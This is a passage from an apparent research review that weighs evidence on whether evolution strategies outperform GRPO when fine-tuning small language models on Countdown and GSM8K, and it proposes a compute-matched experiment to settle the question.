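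None of these three studies matches computation between the two methods. GRPO used more in the original paper, so extra computation can't explain ES's lead there. The difference in running time was probably smaller than four to one, because generating answers takes much of the time in both methods. ES used more computation in Hoy and colleagues' study, so the result shows that ES can reach GRPO's accuracy, but not that it does so with the same resources. They say that GRPO's training had converged, which suggests that more updates at the same settings might not have helped it much.

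In a later paper, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do match estimated computation. They gave ES 32 copies and GRPO eight answers per problem, so ES had four times as many answers, each using a quarter of the computation. They trained three models on GSM8K and a fourth on harder mathematics problems. On average, GRPO improved single-attempt accuracy more in both settings, but ES had a higher chance of at least one correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts. After training on GSM8K, GRPO scored below the untrained model on both the 16-attempt and 32-attempt measures in 15 of 18 comparisons.

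The better method may therefore depend on how many attempts a user can make. This doesn't settle the Countdown dispute, which concerns single-attempt accuracy on a different task. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also compares success over several attempts, but its baselines are released reinforcement-learning checkpoints, so differences in training data and tuning could contribute to its results.

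### Whether GRPO found reward on Countdown

The original GRPO score of 0.5% on Qwen2.5-0.5B looks like a failure to explore. The untrained model solved only about 0.1% of the problems. At that rate, three million attempts would still produce about 3,000 correct answers, and roughly 3% of groups of 30 attempts would contain at least one. These estimates are rough because success rates differ between problems, and the model may have had no chance on most of them.

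The verl runs are better evidence because they started from the same model and sampled the same number of answers. They reached at least 13%, so the exploration budget was large enough for GRPO to learn. The original failure must have had another cause, such as the code, the batch size or the learning rate.

None of the three papers reports how many GRPO groups contained both correct and wrong answers. A plot of total reward wouldn't be a substitute, because a model could earn some reward on every Countdown attempt by formatting its answer correctly, without solving anything. In Abdi and colleagues' version, 10% of the reward is for the right format and 90% is for solving the problem. The example in Qiu and colleagues' paper also includes a small format reward.

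### What the evidence supports

The evidence supports the objection that the original GRPO baseline was badly set up. Replacing it with an untuned baseline from a different library removed 94% of ES's lead on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 72% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Because the new library changed both the code and the hyperparameters, we can't tell how much of the lead was due to hyperparameters alone. Too little exploration is unlikely to explain the lead, at least on these two models.

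This doesn't mean GRPO is better. The clearest result in its favour comes from a study that reports no tuning of ES, and when Hoy and colleagues tuned both methods, ES did at least as well on Countdown. Across their three seeds, ES averaged 74.5% after training on Countdown and GRPO averaged 69.2%. The standard deviations were 0.7 and 4.9 points, so the difference is about 1.9 standard errors. Differences in evaluation may also account for part of the gap, because the untrained model scored 20.8% on Countdown in the ES experiments and 17.2% in the GRPO experiments, when it should have scored the same in both.

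The main open question is whether ES still outperforms a well-tuned GRPO at equal compute. One experiment could answer this for Countdown by training Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, the two models on which the published results disagree, with both methods, using the same prompts, number format, verifier and evaluation program. Each method would get the same number of GPU-hours for tuning. The sweep would vary ES's noise scale and learning rate separately, vary GRPO's learning rate and batch size, and widen any range whose best value lay at its edge.

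The chosen configurations would then need to be rerun with fresh seeds. If scores vary as much as they did for Hoy and colleagues, the difference between the methods' mean scores would have a standard error of about 1.6 points with ten seeds per method, so it would be sensible to treat a difference within three points as a tie. Every run should record GPU-hours, the number of answers and the share of GRPO groups with both correct and wrong answers.

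If GRPO came within three points of ES at equal GPU-hours, ES's original lead on these models would not reflect an advantage over well-tuned GRPO. If ES led by more than three points, Qiu and colleagues' claim would hold for these models on this task. If ES led at equal GPU-hours but not at equal numbers of answers, its advantage would come from needing less computation per answer.
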